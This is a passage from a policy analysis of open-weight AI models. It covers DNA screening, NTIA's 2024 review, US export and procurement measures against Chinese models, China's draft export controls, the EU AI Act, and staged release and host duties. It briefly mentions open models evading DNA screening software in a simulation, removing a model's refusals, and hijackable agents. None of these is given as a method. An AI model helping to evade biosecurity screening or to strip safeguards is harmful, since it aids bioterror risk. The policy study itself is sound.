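| Closed models only, with safeguards | 0.61% | 0.40% |

Screening then removes 0.64 points of yearly risk where open-weight models are available, but only 0.21 where they are not. It also reduces the risk added by moving from closed to open models, from 0.64 points to 0.21. The actual split of the risk reduction between the two measures could be very different, but the pattern holds whenever each blocks some attackers the other misses.

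Screening also has gaps. An attacker may find a supplier in a country that doesn't require screening, and an insider at a laboratory may already have access to dangerous material. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, warns that future models may also help people evade screening. Reflection AI found that open-weight models had some success against screening software in a simulation, although nobody ordered any DNA and commercial systems may be harder to evade. Suppliers can at least test their own systems against the same models, with the refusals removed, and fix the weaknesses they find.

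## Policy record: what rules achieve when substitutes exist

People can avoid a rule about one kind of AI model by switching to a kind it does not cover. Economists call this leakage, and it matters most when the people who switch are the ones the government wanted to stop. Screening by DNA suppliers is harder to avoid this way, because a supplier can refuse a dangerous order whichever model the customer used. Governments have restricted few AI models so far, and never in a way that allows a clean comparison, so the evidence is limited.

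### What NTIA expected in 2024

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered whether the government should restrict open weights. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* calls the marginal risks and benefits extremely difficult to quantify. The agency recommended monitoring the technology and acting later if the evidence justified it.

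NTIA wanted "leading indicators", measurements that would give early warning of danger. Its main example was the capability of the best closed models, since open ones would probably match them "within months or years". Organisations that advised the agency disagreed about how long this would take. The Center for AI Policy estimated 18 months, and Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, calculated that open developers had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but only eight to rival GPT-3.5.

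That warning sign has appeared. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits, in April 2026, and by August the open-weight GLM-5.3 could do the same. Most estimates from 2026 put the lag at three to seven months, near or below the shortest estimate NTIA heard. The estimates come from different tests, so they cannot show exactly how much the lag has shrunk.

The executive order behind NTIA's report covered only models with at least 10 billion parameters. NTIA also warned that smaller models might catch up and that size could be a poor way to judge image and video models. The second warning was justified, because many image generators that run on an ordinary computer are below the threshold, and offenders use such models to make sexual abuse images.

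Monitoring helps only if somebody has decided what to do when a warning comes, and NTIA did not specify a response. The government tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the testers found its hacking ability significantly below that of other frontier models. The result came during a debate over banning Chinese models but did not settle it, because many of the objections to those models were unrelated to hacking.

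### Did restrictions on closed models push users to open ones?

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. The rule exempted weights that anyone could download, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this exemption made open release an "escape hatch". A country facing limits on US technology would have a reason to develop open models, since publishing the weights freed them from US control. Nobody can test this prediction, because the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

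The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models was a better test. According to Lawfare, other suppliers reacted within days. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as a model that any company could run, regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls."

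Lawfare describes all three announcements as responses to the order. That is plausible for the advertising but not for the models, which take far longer than a few days to train. R Street's *Model Panic* argues that the shutdown also helped Chinese open-weight developers. OpenRouter traffic gives this little support, since hardly anyone moved to Z.ai before it released its new model.

Governments and large companies choose suppliers slowly, so leakage may take longer to show. Saif Khan, an expert quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected that much of the world would now prefer Chinese open-weight models to US frontier models, "at least on the margin". Contracts signed over the next few years would be better evidence of leakage than one month of traffic.

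### The US debate after Kimi K3

Kimi K3 made restrictions on open-weight models themselves a live question in Washington. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) revealed that officials had already considered four measures in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could add Chinese developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist.
- Security agencies could warn US companies about the developers.
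- An executive order could let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach.
- New rules could use the department's powers over supply chains.

All four stalled because other officials feared harm to innovation. By July 2026, several of those officials had left and the administration was leaning towards discouraging Chinese models gradually, through government purchasing, threats of blacklisting and publicity about security flaws, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). One source called this "slower and more durable" than a ban.

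An essay in Just Security (2026) argues for restriction, citing weak safeguards in CAISI's tests, smuggled chips, distillation and use by the Chinese military. It also argues that Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China compares the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay about $5 billion to replace it.

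The comparison with telecom equipment exaggerates how hard it is to leave a model. A carrier has to replace equipment on every mast, while a customer who uses models through a gateway can switch almost at once. The comparison fits better when a company has built on a model's weights. For example, the coding tool Cursor based its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and would have to repeat that work to switch to another model.

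More than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, signed a joint letter opposing a ban on open weights. OpenAI signed days later, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. The companies asked policymakers to address unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" and not to restrict distillation itself, since every major laboratory uses it. They also compared open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet (Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*).

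David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. They did not ask for that in public. OpenAI signed the letter, and Anthropic also opposed blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). But a company can oppose a blanket ban and still want narrower limits, and Axios's sources said that large AI companies or their allies had proposed restrictions on open models every few months.

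Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems in the United States. This is a strong objection to rules against all open models but a weaker one to a ban on Chinese models. It has weakened further since August, because Amazon and Meta have released large open-weight models that US companies could use instead.

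In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, published on 24 July, Uren wrote that the Trump administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese technology companies. Four months later, it had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI developers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. The government's voluntary framework for testing models before release also explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

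| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting Chinese developers | Considered, not used | US companies that deal with them |
| Liability for hosts of Chinese models | Considered in 2025, not adopted | US hosting companies |
| Supply-chain rules | In draft in 2025, not adopted | US companies |
| Ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies | In force since October | Federal agencies |
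| Identity checks at overseas data centres | In force since 16 November | Data centres serving companies in China and some other countries |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion | US companies |

The agency ban is the clearest restriction on use. Chan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* that the government said DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors", such as servers in China, and that DeepSeek called the ban an "overstretching of the concept of national security". The servers are a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own service. An agency that runs the weights on its own machines doesn't use those servers, but it would still have to worry about hijacking.

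### Why a ban reaches lawful users and misses misusers

A US ban on Kimi K3 would probably change most US companies' behavior. They have lawyers and auditors, and a fine or lost government contract would cost them more than a cheaper model saves. Even the prospect of disclosure makes them defensive. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses a few Chinese ones only through US providers. Experts in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expected the agency ban on DeepSeek to influence software firms and cloud providers too. A firm that sells one product to both government and private customers may find it simplest to drop DeepSeek for everyone.

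A determined misuser needs only one copy of the weights, and can get it from a foreign site or another user. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reports that this could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. Hosts abroad could also keep running the models without US chips. Alibaba and Huawei had adapted their own processors to Kimi K3 by the day after its release, according to Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. An extra penalty for using a banned model would hardly deter someone willing to risk a long prison sentence for an attack.

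If a ban made 5% of the would-be attackers in the worked example do without AI, the expected number of successful attacks would fall only from 5.0 to 4.8 a year. Defenders would lose more than attackers. Under a US ban, Hugging Face would have had to replace GLM-5.2, the model it used to analyse its break-in, while its attackers carried on. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* likewise argues that research would continue abroad without Americans.

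A ban could still address several of its supporters' concerns about lawful use. It would protect companies from agents that attackers can easily hijack, reduce reliance on Chinese suppliers and send more customers to US developers. A security standard would target the hijacking risk more precisely than a ban based on nationality, because Chinese models differ widely in how well they resist hijacking.

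Any rule about Chinese models also has to define them. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that it has "substantially retrained" and runs on its own infrastructure. A US government website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. The House committees found that much of the US economy's use of Chinese models is hard to track. Companies could avoid a disclosure rule that exempted retrained models by doing a little fine-tuning, but if the rule covered every descendant of a Chinese model, many companies would have trouble finding out whether they were using one.

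### Who is withdrawing from open release?

Limits on supply would have more effect than limits on use, because nobody can copy weights that a developer never publishes. China's government has begun to prepare such limits. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss foreign access to their best models. The strictest option was to bar public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Nine days later, President Xi Jinping praised open source in a speech that also called for early-warning and emergency systems.

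On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The main targets are top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). The draft leaves out technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the final rules are still to come.

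The draft also exempts access through apps and programming interfaces. If the final rules treat publishing a restricted model as an export, a foreign hospital could use that model through its developer's service but not download it. The hospital would then depend on the model's Chinese developer, as Claude's customers depend on Anthropic.

In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open weights. Catherine Thorbecke makes a weaker claim in the Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing is not stopping the releases but is making clear that it can. The exemptions fit Thorbecke's reading better. So does the record described in Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which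 shows that observers have predicted a clampdown ever since DeepSeek released R1, but the models have kept coming.

China also has reasons to keep releasing open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that open weights help offset China's shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a model to optimise for. They expect three tiers of rules, under which basic models can be released freely, frontier models need a security review, and the most sensitive models can be used only within China.

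Western developers have mostly moved towards open release, though some hold back their best models or add conditions. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, published Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model with an Apache 2.0 licence. The Atlantic Council described it as the largest and strongest open-weight model from a Western laboratory at the time, though it trailed the best Chinese ones. Meta, Mistral and Amazon followed in the autumn.

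### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open general-purpose models from some of the duties it places on developers of closed ones. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

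The exemption does not apply if a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this for any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train, and the European Commission can designate others. The developer then has the same duties whether the model is open or closed. It must evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It must also protect the model from theft, though this matters little once the weights are public.

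A standard estimate of the number of calculations used to train a model is six times its active parameters (those used for each token) times the number of training tokens. A model with 42 billion active parameters, like Muse Spark Open, would pass the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens. Models with few active parameters can therefore be very capable and still fall below it.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as free and open-source if it limits commercial use or requires a separate agreement from some users. Moonshot requires such an agreement from large hosts of Kimi K3, which would probably disqualify the model even if it posed no systemic risk.

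Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

In principle this design limits leakage, because a European company cannot escape the rules on the riskiest closed models by choosing an equally risky open one. But the rules are harder to enforce on open models, because a fine has little effect on a developer with no business in Europe, and a withdrawal order cannot remove private copies. The guidelines also leave a gap for altered models, since someone who retrains a model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original training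 computation, and removing a model's refusals takes far less.

### Duties that depend on distance from the frontier

The Act's threshold is a fixed amount of computation. Tse and colleagues instead base duties on how an open-weight model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds the closed frontier would need the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. One at the same level would need standard tests, and one well below it only simple tests and self-regulation.

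This puts the effort where a release adds most, but it depends on how the comparison treats a model that leads in only one field. Examples are a model that trails the frontier in everything except website code, where Kimi K3 briefly took first place, and an imaginary model that trails in everything except virology.

| How the rule measures distance | Leads only in website code | Leads only in virology |
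|---|---|---|
| Average across all fields | Light duties | Light duties |
| Strongest field of any kind | Heaviest duties | Heaviest duties |
| Strongest field among dangerous ones | Light duties | Heaviest duties |

Only the last method gives a sensible result for both. Tse and colleagues' framework is similar in that it covers models that approach the frontier "in risk-relevant domains", but its three levels of duty do not specify a field. The framework also covers only general-purpose models, so a specialised biology model could fall outside it.

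The comparison also needs a suitable closed model. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Mythos Preview was better at hacking, but only selected defenders could use it. GLM-5.3 may still have offered criminals more hacking capability than they could get from closed services with safeguards on. Comparing it with those services is harder, but comes closer to measuring marginal risk.

Relative duties also weaken as the baseline rises. If closed models gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a model that needs full testing today would be 14 points behind in a year, and an equally dangerous new release might then need only a light check. Tse and colleagues partly prevent this with fixed limits. They sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for models that cross a red line, whose release the developer suspends whatever rival models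 can do. They also want developers to check periodically whether small increases in risk have added up.

### Staged release and duties on hosts

Staged release means giving access to a few people first and publishing the weights later, if at all. Until the weights are published, the developer can still fix a fault or cancel the release. *Beyond the Binary* also recommends release in tiers, alongside investment in technical safeguards and society's preparedness. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it in controlled settings, then more users got access through a service, and Z.ai published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

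After a model's weights are published, hosting companies can still look for misuse and block customers. In the yellow zone, Tse and colleagues expect these companies and developers to share the work of reducing risk. These duties don't affect people who run the model privately, so they work best for models that few people have the hardware to run.

For a rough comparison, the equally capable open-weight model in the worked example adds 3.6 expected successes a year, so a two-week delay prevents about 0.14. Hosts can prevent more if half of the 900 people whom the closed model refuses cannot run the open one themselves. If every host turned those 450 people away, expected successes would fall from 5.0 a year to 3.2. If 150 of them found a foreign host that made no checks, expected successes would fall only to 3.8.

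These figures undervalue staged release in one respect, because defenders can use the early stages to find and fix flaws. Two weeks is short for that, and a longer delay hurts the developer more. For an extremely dangerous model, the developer could stop at the first stage, giving outside researchers access without giving anyone the weights.

The liability order that the White House considered in 2025 would have made hosts responsible for security breaches. This would have protected their customers from insecure models, but it would not have protected other people from customers who misuse the models. No host can guarantee a model's security, so many would probably have dropped Chinese models. Large companies could then have run those models on their own machines, but small ones would have lost access.

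Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious one. The US rule of 16 November requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, among others, to identify their end users, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese developers from renting chips they cannot legally buy, so it may slow the supply of new open-weight models. It does not require anyone to look for misuse. A government that wanted hosts to do so could start with similar identity checks, but hosts would also have to examine how customers use the models and, like closed developers, would struggle to tell defenders from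 attackers.
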